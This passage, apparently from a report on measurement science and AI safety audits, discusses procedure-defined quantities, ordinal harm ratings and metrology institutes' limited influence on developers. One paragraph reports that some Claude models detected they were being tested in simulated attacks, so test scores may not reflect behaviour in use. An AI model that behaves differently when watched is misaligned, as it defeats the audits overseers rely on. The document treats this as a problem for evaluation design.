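Sceptics can object that safety, unlike mass, is not a stable quantity, because whether an answer is harmful depends on who asked, what they will do with it and who is judging. The audits in Davis and colleagues' review assessed 33 different qualities. One audit used "trust" to cover fairness, autonomy, transparency, reliability, safety and security, so two audits could both report on trust but assess almost entirely different things.

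Some properties in metrology are defined only by an agreed procedure. JCGM's vocabulary, as Bilson and colleagues quote it, includes Rockwell hardness and the octane number of petrol. Laboratories get comparable results because they all follow the same procedure. Auditors could define a harmful answer similarly, with a fixed marking scheme and a panel of trained judges, and measure how well different panels agree.

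Hardness and octane numbers rank things, but the differences between their values have no fixed meaning. ISO 33406 gives the example of cancer, where the step from stage I to stage III is not the same as the step from stage II to stage IV. Likewise, if judges rate harm from 1 to 5, an auditor can't subtract an average of 3.1 from an average of 3.6 and call the result the loss at a pipeline stage. The auditor can instead choose a threshold, such as a rating of 4 or more, and trace that yes-or-no result through the pipeline.

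A bigger difference is that an AI model, unlike petrol, can behave differently when it is being tested. Developers train models on material that resembles the tests, and some models detect that they are being tested, as several Claude models did in the simulated attacks. The relation between test scores and behaviour in use can therefore change even if the procedure and the judges stay the same. Auditors have to keep comparing test results with records from normal operation, so an agreed procedure won't last as long for AI as it does for petrol.

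The objection is strong against any single number for the safety of an AI system, but much weaker against a budget for one named hazard, such as a person within three metres of a moving robot. People can define that hazard, stage it and check it with a separate instrument. Many risks from language models fall between these extremes because they involve both definite facts, such as whether a maintainer is a real person, and judgements, such as whether an agent acted reasonably on that fact.

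Even where the method works, metrology institutes may struggle to get developers to use it. Participants in the BIPM workshop doubted that large AI developers would take the institutes seriously, and thought it better to work with governments on regulation. NPL acknowledges that the institutes lack the money and staff of large technology companies, and that regulators or specialist organisations should probably carry out continuing checks on deployed systems. A draft resolution for the 2026 General Conference on Weights and Measures, which Rourke quotes, encourages work on metrology for AI and for large sensor networks but sets no requirements for developers.
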